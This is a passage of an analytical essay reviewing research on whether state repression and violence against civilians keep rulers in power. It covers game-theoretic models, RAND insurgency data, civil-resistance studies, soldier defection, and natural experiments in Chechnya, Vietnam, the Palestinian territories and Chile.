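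In this theory, a well-informed government needs less violence to win. If three of every four government bullets hit rebel supporters, matching the rebels' own accuracy, the threshold would fall from 300 bullets to 100. But if the government then dismantled its surveillance, the threshold would rise again and a new challenger might take advantage. Zhukov therefore expects police states to outlast the wars that produce them, with little violence and very little freedom.

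### The dictator's dilemma

Punishing people for what they did requires information about their actions. Anticipating a revolt also requires knowing what they think, and fear makes them hide it. The economist Ronald Wintrobe named this problem in *The Dictator's Dilemma*, a chapter of his 1998 book. He gives the example of the Roman emperor Nero, who was proud of his lyre playing and often entered musical contests. A ruler like Nero cannot use threats or gifts to find out whether the people's worship is genuine. Wintrobe concluded that the more power dictators have over their subjects, the more they have to fear.

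Gehlbach and colleagues model two opposing effects of repression on a ruler's security. Repression can make a ruler less secure, which they illustrate with Nicolae Ceaușescu, Romania's Communist leader. He was visibly shocked when a crowd jeered his speech in Bucharest in December 1989, and he was dead within four days. But repression also makes a revolt easier to stop, so they doubt that it always makes a ruler less secure.

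In the model, neither the ruler nor the opposition knows whether the ruler is popular. Both see a public signal, such as the mood of a rally. A popular ruler always gets cheers, while an unpopular one gets them with probability q, which rises with repression because people become more afraid to be honest. The ruler then decides whether to mobilize the security forces. Mobilizing guarantees survival but reduces the ruler's payoff, though by less in a more repressive state. If the ruler doesn't mobilize, the opposition may challenge the ruler, and it wins if the ruler is unpopular.

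Suppose the ruler has a 30% chance of being popular. If the crowd cheers, that chance becomes 0.3 / (0.3 + 0.7 × q).

- In a mild regime with q = 0.1, this is 81%. If the opposition needs more than a 20% chance of winning, it doesn't try, and the ruler survives without mobilizing.
- In a harsher regime with q = 0.5, it is only 46%. The opposition will now attack an unguarded ruler. If mobilizing is still expensive, the ruler may gamble that the cheers are sincere, and will lose power 54% of the time.
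- In a very harsh regime with q = 0.9, it is 32%. Cheers mean little, but mobilizing is cheap, so the ruler does it every time, often for nothing.

In this example, the ruler is in most danger at the middle level of repression. The opposition's beliefs matter as much as the ruler's, which is why Gehlbach and colleagues think partly competitive elections can help an autocrat. A convincing win discourages challengers, even though such wins are sometimes fraudulent. They find that a ruler who can easily build a repressive apparatus tends to use elections as a substitute for repression. When building one is moderately hard, having elections makes the ruler want more repression.

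The model assumes that both sides see the same signal. A ruler who privately knew their true popularity would never mobilize unnecessarily, and an unpopular one could sometimes bluff by looking relaxed. It is unclear whether surveillance could provide that knowledge. Cameras show who attends a rally, and messages show what people dare to write, but people who know they are monitored have a reason to feign support in both. This also distorts the data a government might use to train AI. The ruler would learn more from private behavior that people don't think to disguise.

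### Rulers who replace terror with spin

If fear has these drawbacks, a ruler might do better by being popular, or at least by seeming competent. *Informational Autocrats* (Guriev and Treisman, 2019) argues that many recent dictators have chosen this approach. Whereas Hitler and Stalin terrorized people and tried to remake their values, the newer autocrats try only to persuade the public that they govern well, and open violence would undercut that image.

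The theory divides society into a well-informed elite, which can tell when a ruler is incompetent, and a general public that can't. The ruler bribes or censors the elite to keep it from telling the public. Guriev and Treisman find some support for this division in Gallup surveys. In democracies, highly educated people are more likely than others to approve of their government, while in authoritarian states they tend to be more critical.

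They also collected data on leaders who came to power after 1945 and ruled a nondemocracy for at least five years. Of those who took office in the 1980s, 62% had more than ten political killings a year, compared with 28% of those who took office in the 2000s. The share who held over 1,000 political prisoners in their worst year fell from 59% for the 1970s group to 16% for the 2000s group. Better monitoring should have made recent violence look worse, so the real decline may be larger. However, Hassan and colleagues cite a critique of standard human rights measures, according to which human rights may not have improved.

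Many of the methods that replaced political killing are still coercive. Singapore's Lee Kuan Yew ended a student occupation by cordoning off the schools, cutting the water and electricity, and telling parents that dysentery would spread. Other governments detain activists for a few days at a time, or threaten their jobs, housing and travel documents. These methods draw less attention than a massacre and may be safer for the ruler. Among leaders who had left office, 36% of those with no recorded political killings were in exile, in prison or dead within a year, compared with 86% of those with more than 10,000 killings a year. Guriev and Treisman do not claim that the killings caused this difference.

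Surveillance would help a ruler under this theory too, by making it easier to find the few people who could expose the ruler and to bribe or harass them before the public hears anything. The ruler would use little visible violence as long as the propaganda worked. When it stops working, the ruler has less of an image to protect and may return to terror. Treisman acknowledged in The Conversation in 2025 that such rulers may do this in a crisis, and that China and North Korea still rule through fear and surveillance.

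Vladimir Putin, one of the original examples, made this change after invading Ukraine in 2022. In an interview with Project Syndicate, Guriev said that Putin had overestimated Russia's military and underestimated Ukraine's will to resist, and that dictators are prone to such errors because they lack critical feedback. When Putin failed to win quickly, he turned to fear, censorship and crude repression. A better-informed autocrat might have avoided the mistake and continued to rule mostly by propaganda.

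## Comparisons of whole wars and crackdowns

A ruler who returns to ruling by fear, as Putin did, expects fear to keep him in power. The most direct way to test this is to look at many wars and crackdowns and count how often the harsh governments won.

### RAND's 71 insurgencies

In *Paths to Victory* (2013), the research organization RAND compared 71 insurgencies that ended between the Second World War and 2010. Its researchers wrote a history of each war, divided it into one to five phases, and recorded nearly 300 factors, such as whether the government punished whole communities. They excluded one war with no clear result and the wars whose outcomes they attributed to the end of colonialism or apartheid, which left 59.

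In 44 of these 59 cases, the government concentrated on eliminating the insurgents, an approach RAND calls "iron fist." In the other 15, it gave at least as much attention to people's reasons for rebelling. Iron-fist governments won 32 percent of the time, and the others won 73 percent. Killing and capturing rebels is mostly brute force, so another of RAND's tests comes closer to measuring coercion. Of the 33 governments that combined collective punishment with escalating repression, 23 lost.

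The harsh governments may have won less often because they were fighting harder wars. *Death Solves All Problems* (Byman, 2016) cites research in which governments were most likely to kill civilians deliberately when the rebels were strong and the government lacked the intelligence to find them. A government in that position might lose whatever it did. Suppose that governments beat weak rebels 80% of the time and strong rebels 20% of the time, whatever methods they used. If 35 of the 44 iron-fist governments and two of the other 15 faced strong rebels, the win rates would be 32% and 72%. This example is invented, but it shows that RAND's gap could appear even if repression did not hurt a government's chances.

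RAND says the repressive governments that won did so because they also found ways to reduce support for the rebels. Every winning government cut the rebels' "tangible support" (recruits, weapons, money, intelligence and sanctuary), showed that it was committed to winning, and adapted when the rebels changed tactics. No losing government did all three.

Tangible support is different from popularity. Governments won 12 of the 14 wars in which they cut the rebels' supplies while the rebels remained popular. They lost all three of the wars in which most people backed the government but the rebels kept getting supplies. So a government could win without being liked, which fits Zhukov's theory that rebellions collapse when they can't replace their losses.

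RAND also made a scorecard of 15 good practices and 11 bad ones. Every government with more good practices than bad in the decisive phase won, and every government with more bad than good lost. This result is weaker evidence than it seems, because RAND built the scorecard from the same wars it used to test it. Some of the good practices, such as making people in government-held areas feel secure, also come close to describing a government that is already winning. And it's much easier to see that a government was committed once you know that it won.

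The median government victory took 11 years, and the median defeat took just under eight. Rebels had the upper hand in 32 of the 58 earlier phases of wars that governments eventually won. Anyone who had judged these governments' methods after two or three years would have called many of the methods failures.

### The case for force against civilians

The finding about supplies supports part of a much harsher argument. Hazelton, in *The 'Hearts and Minds' Fallacy* (2017), argues that governments defeat insurgencies by buying off rival elites and using force against both the rebels and their civilian supporters. Reform and popular support are unnecessary. Hazelton lists three requirements:

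- a cheap deal with rivals such as warlords or traditional rulers, who supply fighters and information
- brute force to control civilians, so that food and recruits stop reaching the rebels
- coercive force to break the rebels' will and ability to fight

Under this theory, the government can keep a farmer from feeding the rebels by moving the farmer behind a fence and rationing the rice, without having to persuade or even frighten the farmer into refusing.

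Hazelton tested the theory on three wars that people often cite as models of good counterinsurgency. Her *International Security* policy brief, *Why Good Governance Does Not Defeat Insurgencies*, summarizes the results and describes what the governments did.

In Malaya, where Britain fought communist rebels from the late 1940s, British forces burned down communities and moved about half a million civilians into camps that controlled their food, medical care and movements. They deported more than 30,000 people and held 34,000 without trial for more than 28 days. Malaya became independent in 1957, but Britain had planned this since 1942, so Hazelton doesn't count it as a concession.

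Between 1965 and 1975, British-led forces in Dhofar, a region of Oman, turned villages into armed camps and shelled and bombed areas where civilians lived. Successive sultans refused to share power more widely. From 1979 to 1992, El Salvador's US-backed government destroyed villages and murdered peaceful opponents, including Archbishop Óscar Romero. It made its main reforms only after the peace agreement.

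The cases are well chosen in one respect, because they are standard examples of winning hearts and minds. If even these involved camps and bombing, their reputation is wrong. But all three governments survived, as did the two in Greece and the Philippines that Hazelton added in a later book, *Bullets Not Ballots*. Looking only at governments that survived can't show that force against civilians raises a government's chances, because governments that lost may have used just as much. In RAND's data, 23 losing governments tried collective punishment and escalating repression, which suggests that many did.

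El Salvador also fits the theory less well than Malaya and Dhofar do. The policy brief describes coalitions with rival elites only in Malaya and Dhofar, and El Salvador is the only one of the three wars that the government didn't win militarily. This might mean deals with elites matter more than violence, though one case is very weak evidence.

In *Response to Article Review 87*, Fitzsimmons (2018) argues that it is inaccurate to say that the government in Malaya made no reforms or that it had effectively beaten the rebels by 1949, and questionable to call the resettlement villages prison camps. The date of the defeat matters because later events can't have caused it. An early date would rule out later reforms as causes, but it would also rule out most of the resettlement, which began in 1950.

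Fitzsimmons thinks success in Malaya was "overdetermined." The government had social programs, effective military operations, agreements among ethnic groups and a British commitment to independence. The rebels were isolated and had no outside help, and the Korean War created a boom in tin and rubber that kept the economy going. With so many advantages at once, nobody can say how much the camps contributed.

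### Where the accounts disagree

Byman's count makes repressive governments look more successful than RAND's *Paths to Victory* does. Using another RAND dataset, Byman reports that autocracies won 16 of 40 insurgencies and lost 12. Most of the remaining 12 had mixed outcomes, in which both sides gained something. *Paths to Victory* has no mixed category and assigns each such case to whichever side did better. If we assigned Byman's remaining 12 cases the same way, the autocracies' win rate could be anywhere from 40% to 70%. Counting autocracies is also different from counting iron-fist campaigns, since some autocracies make concessions and some democracies have fought brutal colonial wars.

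Part of the disagreement is about what counts as success. Hazelton counts El Salvador as a success because the government stayed in power. It would be a failure if success meant that repression made Salvadorans accept their government. Hazelton agrees that the public never came over to the government's side in any of the three wars, so in the terms used earlier, these governments survived without willing cooperation.

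RAND and Hazelton do disagree about reform. RAND found that government reforms were associated with shorter wars and longer peace afterward, while Hazelton argues that reforms are unnecessary and often impossible. Both could be partly right if reform helps but governments can win without it. They also disagree about harm to civilians, which RAND's scorecard counts against a government and Hazelton considers critical to success. This disagreement is also smaller than it looks, because a government that harms civilians can still get a positive score by doing enough other things well.

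Byman explains how some autocracies defeat rebels. The Soviet Union deported roughly 10 percent of the population of the Baltic states during and after the Second World War, which cut the guerrillas there off from food and supplies. Autocracies also tend to have many informers and can censor news of a war that is going badly. Some buy off an elite. When jihadists rebelled in Egypt in the 1990s, Hosni Mubarak's government gave the religious establishment concessions in return for its support.

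The same governments have serious weaknesses. They can't trust many of their conscripts to fight rebels, and corruption lets the rebels buy weapons. Their closed political systems keep bad news from reaching the top and often produce poor officers. Repression also leaves people bitter, which makes war more likely if the state ever eases it. Byman also points to Anastasio Somoza's government in Nicaragua, which repressed on a vast scale and fell anyway.

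Ucko (2016) argues in *Cruel to be Kind* that autocracies usually combine violence with attempts to win people over, as Russia did by rebuilding Chechnya's capital. These attempts often fail because they follow the regime's ideology instead of local needs. Ucko thinks such regimes often stay in power by controlling information and maintaining a presence in schools, mosques and other institutions, and that violence alone is rarely decisive.

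Violence can also destroy what a ruler wants to control. In Afghanistan, the Soviet Union tried to win over farmers with economic projects and land redistribution, but it also razed the land it thought was feeding the rebels. Within three years, the Afghan government had almost no tax base and depended on imported food. A ruler might accept this only if starving the rebels mattered and having a working country did not.

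### Protest movements and backlash

Many governments face mass protests rather than guerrillas. In *Why Civil Resistance Works* (2011), the political scientists Erica Chenoweth and Maria Stephan compared 323 violent and nonviolent campaigns from 1900 to 2006 that tried to overthrow a government, expel an occupier or secede. They counted a campaign as a success if it fully achieved its goal within a year of its peak and clearly affected the outcome. By this standard, 53% of the nonviolent campaigns and 26% of the violent ones succeeded. In an earlier article, they found that nonviolent campaigns that faced a crackdown were more than six times as likely to succeed fully as violent campaigns that faced one.

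They think size is the main reason. More people can join a boycott than a guerrilla band, and a large and varied crowd is more likely to include friends and relatives of the soldiers.

Chenoweth reported in 2020 that fewer than 34% of nonviolent campaigns had succeeded since 2010, down from as many as 65% in the 1990s. Only about 8% of violent campaigns had succeeded since 2010, so governments seem to have become better at surviving both. Chenoweth also noted that average peak participation in nonviolent campaigns had fallen from 2.7% of the population in the 1990s to 1.3%, that movements had come to rely too much on street demonstrations, and that governments had learned from earlier uprisings.

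Critics object that many campaigns coded as "nonviolent" included riots, arson or fights with police. Mohammad Ali Kadivar and Neil Ketchley found in 2018 that riots were associated with political liberalization in 103 nondemocracies, so riots may explain some of the success credited to nonviolence. The data also include only campaigns with at least 1,000 participants. This leaves out movements that the secret police break up when they have only fifty members, and so makes repression look less effective than it is. People may also choose peaceful protest mainly where they expect the government to hold back.

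Research on backlash is even harder to add up. Ritter, Sun and Tyson (2025), in *Backlash*, reviewed 91 articles on how people respond to repression, most of them published between 2004 and 2023. The articles don't measure the same thing:

| Outcome | Articles | Found backlash | Found the opposite |
|---|---|---|---|
| Protest or other dissent | 58 | 60.3% | 25.9% |
| Public opinion | 33 | 57.6% | 42.4% |

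The remaining articles on dissent found that repression sometimes raised it and sometimes lowered it. For public opinion, "the opposite" means that support for the government held steady or rose. Ritter and colleagues found many of the articles by searching for the words "backlash" and "backfire," which favors studies that were looking for backlash, so the table does not show that repression has a 60% chance of backfiring. A fall in approval ratings is also a much smaller problem for a president than a crowd of protesters outside the palace.

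The articles usually explain backlash by anger, by changes in how easily activists can organize, or by what people learn about their government, but few test the explanation. Researchers may know that approval fell after police beat protesters without having asked anyone whether they were angry. Ritter and colleagues use a formal model to show why researchers can't tell which explanation is right from the size of the next protest. Bystanders who become angry and more willing to march give activists a reason to put in more effort, and more effort by activists also gives bystanders a reason to march. The crowd would grow whichever change came first.

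Repression can appear to backfire or to work depending on whether researchers study a whole organization or only some of its members. Sullivan and Davenport (2017), in *The rebel alliance strikes back*, followed the Republic of New Africa, the Black Nationalist organization mentioned earlier. After repression, the organization as a whole challenged the government more. Members who had personally experienced repression also took part more often, but members who hadn't experienced it withdrew.

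### Why soldiers and police stop obeying

Only nine of the 91 articles distinguish the ruler who orders repression from the people who carry it out. The rest assume that someone will obey the order, although the outcome of many uprisings depends on whether enforcers obey. Enforcers can bring a ruler down without joining the protesters, just by staying in their barracks or aiming over people's heads.

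A soldier with orders to shoot has to guess who will be in charge next month. Let *q* be the soldier's estimate of the chance that the regime falls. *P* is the punishment for refusing if it survives, *F* is the extra punishment for having obeyed if it falls, and *m* is how much the soldier hates the idea of shooting these particular people. The soldier refuses when

q × F + m > (1 − q) × P

Suppose P is 100, F is 60 and m is 10. The soldier then refuses only if he or she thinks the regime has more than about a 56% chance of falling. If the crowd includes the soldier's neighbors and m rises to 40, the threshold drops to about 38%.

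The soldier's estimate of q depends mostly on what he expects other soldiers to do. If each expects the rest to shoot, the regime looks safe and they all shoot. But if one well-known unit publicly refuses, the other soldiers' estimates of q rise, and an obedient army can become useless within a day. This is why such collapses are sudden and hard to predict, even for the ruler.

Rulers can influence every part of the formula. They can send troops from another region, who have fewer ties to the crowd, or set up rival forces that watch each other. They can also make enforcers share the guilt. A policeman who has already killed protesters may expect a new government to punish him whether or not he obeys the next order. F is then close to zero, and with m at 10 he keeps shooting until he thinks the regime's chance of falling is above 90%. A ruler who replaced the soldiers with machines might not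 need any of these measures.

### Belarus, Bangladesh and Iran

In August 2020, Alexander Lukashenko claimed 80% of the vote in Belarus's presidential election, and crowds of more than 100,000 people marched in Minsk. The police beat and tortured detainees and made over 30,000 arrests by the end of the year, but only a handful of protesters died. Some officers resigned, and a few filmed themselves throwing away their uniforms, but no unit changed sides. Vladimir Putin announced in late August that Russia had a police force ready to help Lukashenko, which must have made the regime look safer to anyone thinking of quitting. The marches ended that winter, and Lukashenko stayed in power.

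In Bangladesh, students began protesting in July 2024 against a quota that reserved government jobs for the descendants of independence fighters. After police, paramilitaries and supporters of the ruling party attacked them, the protesters demanded that Prime Minister Sheikh Hasina resign. The UN human rights office later estimated that as many as 1,400 people died between July 1 and August 15, most of them shot by the security forces. The government that replaced Hasina's officially listed 834 deaths.

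The army had helped enforce a curfew in July. But in early August, junior officers told the army chief, General Waker-uz-Zaman, that they didn't want to fire on protesters. According to Reuters, he and his generals decided on the night of August 4 that their troops would not shoot civilians to enforce a new curfew. Huge crowds marched into Dhaka the next day, and Hasina fled to India. Waker-uz-Zaman was related to her by marriage, and she had appointed him only that June.

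The police behaved differently, and some were still shooting people in Dhaka on the day Hasina fled. The formula would predict this, because the police had done much of the killing in July and so had less to gain by stopping. In November 2025, a Bangladeshi court sentenced Hasina to death in her absence and gave her police chief, who had testified against her, five years in prison.

Iran's protests began in late December 2025, when shopkeepers in Tehran closed their stores over the collapse of the currency. They soon spread to every province and turned against the regime. On January 8, 2026, the government cut off the internet, and over the next two days its forces killed people on a scale Iran had not seen in decades. The government put the death toll at 3,117. The US-based monitoring group HRANA had confirmed about 7,000 deaths by February, and some press estimates exceeded 30,000. The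 blackout makes it hard to narrow this range.

No large Iranian unit is known to have changed sides. The regime relied heavily on the Revolutionary Guards, a force separate from the regular army, with its own businesses and militia, the Basij. Members of the Guards had more to lose than ordinary conscripts if the regime fell, and many had taken part in earlier crackdowns. The killings cleared the streets within days. But the United States and Israel attacked Iran at the end of February, so we can't learn much from later events about how long the fear would have lasted.

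Three cases can fit almost any theory, so these crackdowns are weak evidence of a threshold effect, even though they appear to fit one perfectly when ordered by number of deaths. The government of Belarus killed very few people and survived, Bangladesh's government killed perhaps a thousand and fell, and Iran's government killed many thousands and the protests stopped. A different choice of three cases could reverse the pattern.

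The number of deaths may also depend on whether the enforcers obeyed, rather than determine the outcome. Hasina's government might have killed many more people if the army had been willing, while Iran's could kill thousands because its forces kept shooting. Rulers also choose their methods with their own forces in mind. Lukashenko may have relied on arrests because they were enough or because he doubted that his police would fire into crowds week after week, and the death toll in Belarus would be the same either way.

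## Village and district data on violence and resistance

During the Second World War, German tanks razed Liakhovo, a Russian village caught between German troops and Soviet partisans. The number of partisan bands in the region then rose from 39 to 74 because existing bands split up when German violence made it dangerous to gather in large groups. The increase was therefore not evidence of backlash. Lyall (2009), in *Does Indiscriminate Violence Incite Insurgent Attacks?*, uses this example to explain that a fair test needs a similar village that the Germans left alone and a count of attacks in both places before and after.

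Records from single villages and districts make such comparisons possible, and in a few cases something close to chance decided who suffered.

### Random shelling in Chechnya

Russian troops entered Chechnya in 1999, and by the spring of 2000 the rebels had turned to guerrilla warfare. Over the next several years, Russian artillery at two bases shelled villages for reasons that seem to have had little to do with the villagers' actions. The artillery at Shali, which did 71% of the shelling, practiced "harassment and interdiction," firing at random times, without evidence of enemy movement, to make travel dangerous for rebels. Lyall attributes most of the shelling from the other base, Khankala, to accidents and drunk soldiers.

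Artillery at the bases could reach 147 towns and villages and hit 73 of them at least once between June 2000 and December 2005. The 159 strikes in the study killed at least 265 people. For each strike, Lyall matched the village hit with one that the artillery didn't hit at the time. The two were similar in population, poverty, altitude and other traits, and in the number of rebel attacks and Russian sweeps in the previous 90 days. For example, Lyall matched Sharo-Argun (population 540), where a strike killed one resident, with Guni (population 710). Both were poor mountain villages in the same rebel commander's territory.

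| Average rebel attacks per village | 90 days before | 90 days after | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shelled | 2.11 | 1.50 | −0.61 |
| Not shelled | 2.15 | 2.05 | −0.10 |

Attacks fell by 0.51 more in the shelled villages than in the others, which is 24% of the shelled villages' starting level. Over all the strikes, that is about 81 fewer attacks (95% confidence interval 28 to 136). The rebels don't seem to have moved their attacks to neighboring villages, because attacks fell by about the same amount in villages near the shelled ones (7%) as in villages near the others (6%).

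The compliance condition doesn't predict this result, because the guns are as likely to hit a village that drives out the rebels as one that feeds them. Lyall suggests that villagers may still blame the rebels for the shelling and press them to stop attacking, and that a weak group that depends on the villagers has to listen. The shelling would then work as coercion, but only because villagers misunderstood it. It may also have worked as brute force, since it was meant to keep rebels from moving around and it left unexploded shells in fields and forests. A count of attacks doesn't show whether rebels were afraid to attack or unable to reach their targets.

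A writer on the international relations blog Duck of Minerva doubted that this kind of fire is ever truly random. Matching villages on earlier attacks removes the most obvious form of this problem, in which gunners shell a village after an unusually violent month and attacks then fall back to normal. Matching can't account for anything only the Russian officers knew.

The study is also limited by its 90-day window. Lyall considers this long enough to catch the immediate response, because villages that retaliated usually did so within two weeks. But the study would miss a teenager who joined the rebels two years later, or a man who left to fight in another district. Lyall warns against using the result to predict who wins wars.

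### Rounded scores and bombing in Vietnam

In contrast, *Aerial Bombing and Counterinsurgency in the Vietnam War* (Kocher, Pepinsky and Kalyvas, 2011) found that American bombing of civilians in South Vietnam shifted control of hamlets toward the Viet Cong, the communist insurgents. The study used the US military's ratings of which side controlled each hamlet.

Pilots bombed places where the Viet Cong were already strong, which makes the effect of the bombing hard to isolate. Kocher and colleagues dealt with this partly by using an *instrument*, something that changes how much bombing a hamlet gets but has no other effect on the outcome. Their instrument was Viet Cong strength in July and August 1969, which helped determine where bombs fell in September. Dell and Querubin (2017), in *Nation Building Through Foreign Intervention*, object that this earlier strength probably affected the outcome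 in another way, because guerrillas who held a hamlet in August were likely to hold it in October whether or not anyone bombed it.

Dell and Querubin found a better instrument in declassified Air Force histories. A computer combined the answers to 169 questions about each hamlet into a security score between 1 and 5 and printed it rounded to the nearest whole number. A hamlet that scored 2.49 got a 2, and one that scored 2.51 got a 3, though they were almost equally secure. Air Force planners used the printed number as one factor in choosing targets, so the hamlet with the 2 was more likely to be bombed.

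To see how this yields an estimate, suppose planes bomb 30% of the hamlets just below a cutoff and 20% of those just above it. Later, 41% of the first group have a guerrilla squad, compared with 38% of the second. For every 100 hamlets, the first group therefore has 10 more that were bombed and 3 more with squads. If rounding affected squads only through bombing, the 10 extra bombed hamlets must account for the 3 extra squads, so bombing raised the chance of a squad by 3/10, or 30 percentage points. The estimate applies only to hamlets where rounding determined whether planes bombed them, but these are the hamlets where planners had a real choice.

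Dell and Querubin checked the assumption. Hamlets on either side of the cutoffs were similar before they got their scores, and the military doesn't seem to have used the scores to assign ground or naval forces. In a 1969 trial, the computer calculated scores but nobody distributed them, and rounding had no effect.

The table gives their estimates of what happened when a place went from no bombing to the average amount.

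| Outcome | Change in percentage points |
|---|---|
| Village has a Viet Cong guerrilla squad (average 38%) | +27 |
| Viet Cong political organization is active | +25 |
| Viet Cong attack local forces, officials or civilians | +9 |
| Local government collects taxes | −25 |
| People have access to a primary school | −16 |
| People take part in noncommunist civic groups | −13 |

The guerrilla squads consisted of local part-time fighters, so troops arriving from elsewhere can't explain their growth. Bombing also worsened a hamlet's security score in the next quarter. This made further bombing more likely, because the military used these computer-generated scores to choose targets.

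The leaflets that American planes dropped help explain the failure. One showed a flattened village and warned, "if you support the Viet Cong, your village will look like this." Others told people to ask the Viet Cong to leave, but unarmed villagers could hardly force them to go. A common type of bomber put only half its bombs within 447 feet of the target, so even a village that complied could still be hit.

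Dell and Querubin also compared hamlets on either side of a boundary between two military regions. The Army, which relied on heavy firepower, ran one region. The Marines ran the other, where they placed small units in villages and built schools and roads. On the Marines' side, the Viet Cong were present less often and attacked less, and people thought better of the United States and the South Vietnamese government. The two services may have differed in other ways, and the comparison doesn't show whether the Marines did better than no intervention would have.

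### Why the two wars point in opposite directions

Lyall's short window doesn't seem to explain the conflict with the Vietnam findings. Anger can take time to turn into violence, but the backlash in Vietnam was fast enough that a 90-day study would have detected it. Kocher and colleagues found effects within about three months, and Dell and Querubin found the damage in the next quarter's score.

The amount of violence alone doesn't explain why it worked better in Chechnya than in Vietnam. The United States dropped about 500 pounds of explosives per resident of South Vietnam, while the artillery strikes in Chechnya killed fewer than two people each on average. However, the shelling came on top of a brutal campaign of sweeps, killings and disappearances that affected shelled and unshelled villages alike, so Lyall measured the effect of additional violence on people already under severe pressure.

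Many Chechens saw the Russians as foreigners after two centuries of resisting them, so the fact that the Vietnamese were fighting foreigners also doesn't do much to explain the difference between the two cases.

The strength of the rebels is a better explanation. According to Lyall, the Chechen rebels shrank from an estimated 10,000 to 12,000 fighters at the start of the war to between 500 and 750 by 2005. The Viet Cong had sympathizers in almost every branch of the South Vietnamese army, and the Soviets warned them when American bombers were heading for their headquarters. A Vietnamese farmer who wanted revenge could often join a squad in the same village, while an equally angry Chechen might have found nobody to join. This fits Zhukov's argument that outside support raises the threshold at which repression works. But this explanation was made after the fact, and many others could fit just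 two wars.

If one of the two results is wrong, it is more likely to be the Chechen one. Chechnya looks more like the exception given other research that Dell and Querubin cite, which found that civilian deaths caused by counterinsurgents led to more attacks in Afghanistan, though not in Iraq, and that military force made violence worse in Mexico's drug war. The rounding rule is also a more convincing source of random variation than the habits of Russian gunners.

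### House demolitions for what people did and where they lived

Shelling and bombing are both indiscriminate, so these studies can't show whether the same penalty would work better if it depended on what people did. Israel's demolition of Palestinian homes allows that comparison. *Counter-Suicide-Terrorism* (Benmelech, Berrebi and Klor, 2015) studies demolitions during the second Palestinian uprising, which began in 2000. The Israeli army carried out *punitive* demolitions of the homes of suicide bombers and people involved in attacks, and *precautionary* demolitions of houses chosen for their location, regardless of what their owners had done.

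The researchers matched records of punitive and precautionary demolitions to records of suicide attacks and compared changes across districts over time. Punitive demolitions led to an immediate fall in suicide attacks, while precautionary demolitions led to a rise. Both effects faded with time and distance.

People lost their homes in both cases, so the severity of the punishment can't easily explain the difference. The compliance condition does predict it, because a family could expect to escape a punitive demolition if none of its members took part in an attack, but could do nothing about living near a road the army wanted to clear. Punitive demolitions were selective only in a limited sense, though, because the bomber was already dead and the army was punishing relatives who may have known nothing about the attack.

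The evidence is weaker than the evidence from Vietnam in one respect, because no rounding rule decided which houses the army destroyed. The army demolished bombers' homes after attacks, often while it was also arresting people and closing roads. Those measures, or a wave of attacks ending by itself, may explain some of the decline.

### How much violence it takes

Zhukov looked for a threshold effect in Chechnya using records of 35,130 government actions and 9,451 rebel attacks between 2000 and 2012, sorted by district and month. The result is a *dose-response curve*, which gives the expected number of rebel attacks in a district for each level of government violence the month before. The method gives more weight to months in which the government's actions were surprising given local conditions.

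One version of the curve is a parabola on a logarithmic scale:

ln(attacks next month) = β1 × T + β2 × T² + other factors

T is the number of government operations. If β1 is positive and β2 is negative, attacks rise and then fall as T increases. The estimated curve predicts fewer than one attack in a district after a month with no government violence, 18 after a month with 100 operations, and fewer than one after a month with 250. A second version of the model allows a sudden break instead of a smooth turn. It predicts 26 attacks after 100 operations and a peak of 297 just before the break, at 187 operations. Beyond the break, it predicts fewer than 20.

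Zhukov then estimated curves for 71 countries, using four datasets of violent events and protests. The table shows how many countries had each shape.

| Dataset | Countries | Rise then fall, smooth | Rise then fall, break | Only rise, smooth | Only rise, break |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Armed Conflict Location and Event Data | 52 | 94% | 96% | 4% | 2% |
| Uppsala georeferenced events | 33 | 85% | 94% | 12% | 6% |
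| Worldwide Atrocities | 24 | 60% | 65% | 5% | 5% |
| Social Conflict Analysis Database | 35 | 71% | 80% | 9% | 3% |

The falling half of the curve depends on very few observations. The average Chechen district had 17 government operations a month, far below either turning point. Zhukov acknowledges that most observations lie on the rising side, and suggests that repression often looks counterproductive because governments rarely use enough of it.

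The predicted peak is 297 attacks, but the highest number in any district and month was 64. Such errors can happen with so little data. The model assumes that each extra operation multiplies attacks by a constant factor of nearly 1.03, which over enough operations produces numbers far above any observed. The predicted drop at the break is therefore mostly a drop from a level that never occurred. The two versions also differ on the effect of extreme repression. After 250 operations, the smooth curve predicts almost no attacks, while the other version allows for nearly 20, about four times the district average.

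The smooth curve could also mislead because a parabola is symmetric, so its rising side helps determine how it falls. If attacks rose for a while and then leveled off, a fitted parabola could still turn downward. In every group of countries that Zhukov compares, the median country's curve peaks at about half the highest level of repression recorded there. A parabola would peak there if attacks were equally low after a month with no repression and after the single most repressive month, so one unusual month per country could produce much of the pattern.

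There is also reason to doubt the rising half of the curve. Most Chechen months lie on it, yet Lyall found that shelling reduced attacks in the same war. Zhukov's data combine arrests, sweeps, air strikes and other actions, and Russian commanders chose where to carry out most of them. If they sent troops where they expected trouble, that alone could produce the rise. The weights can correct only for conditions that Zhukov measured, not for anything else the commanders knew.

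The curve also doesn't measure killing, because an arrest and an air strike each count as one action. A month with 250 operations could involve mass arrests and few deaths.

Zhukov also tested whether governments with better information need less violence, using the number of secret police agencies as a stand-in for information. For countries in the top tenth by number of agencies, the median threshold was 5.7 standard deviations above the average monthly level of repression, compared with 11.5 for other countries. In the version with a break, the figures were 1.3 and 3.9. Governments that face dangerous opponents probably create more agencies, and Zhukov argues that this should have raised their thresholds, so the true difference may be larger.

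The size of the difference depends on how we measure it. As a share of the most repression recorded in any month, the smooth curve's thresholds are nearly the same, at 49% for countries with many agencies and 51% for the rest. The version with a break shows a larger gap, at 16% and 24%. The number of agencies is also a poor measure of how much a government knows, because rulers sometimes create several forces to spy on each other. This test gives only modest support to the plausible idea that information can replace violence.

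### Police tactics in Chile

Counting operations lumps together different forms of repression. Khawaja's 1993 study of the West Bank found that most forms of repression increased collective action but raids on homes reduced it. *The Backlash Effect of State Coercion* (Castro 2024) cites this study and makes a similar comparison for Chile, where a subway fare increase in October 2019 set off months of protest.

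Castro combined press records of 3,318 protests with 2,305 acts of repression described in legal complaints by Chile's human rights institute. The data cover 346 municipalities on each of 74 days. The table shows the estimates converted into the change in expected protests per additional recorded act of repression. A dash marks an estimate too uncertain to distinguish from zero.

| Tactic | Acts the day before | Acts over 3 days | Acts over 7 days |
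|---|---|---|---|
| Rubber bullets | – | −4% | −2% |
| Beatings | – | – | −8% |
| Arrests | – | +8% | – |
| Tear gas and water cannons | – | – | +25% |

The tactics that caused the worst injuries were associated with fewer protests, and milder tactics with more. Rubber bullets blinded many protesters in one or both eyes, so it was reasonable to stay home. Castro also says beatings provoked more protest the next day, but this result is clear only in a simpler model that leaves out factors such as the weather and the number of police.

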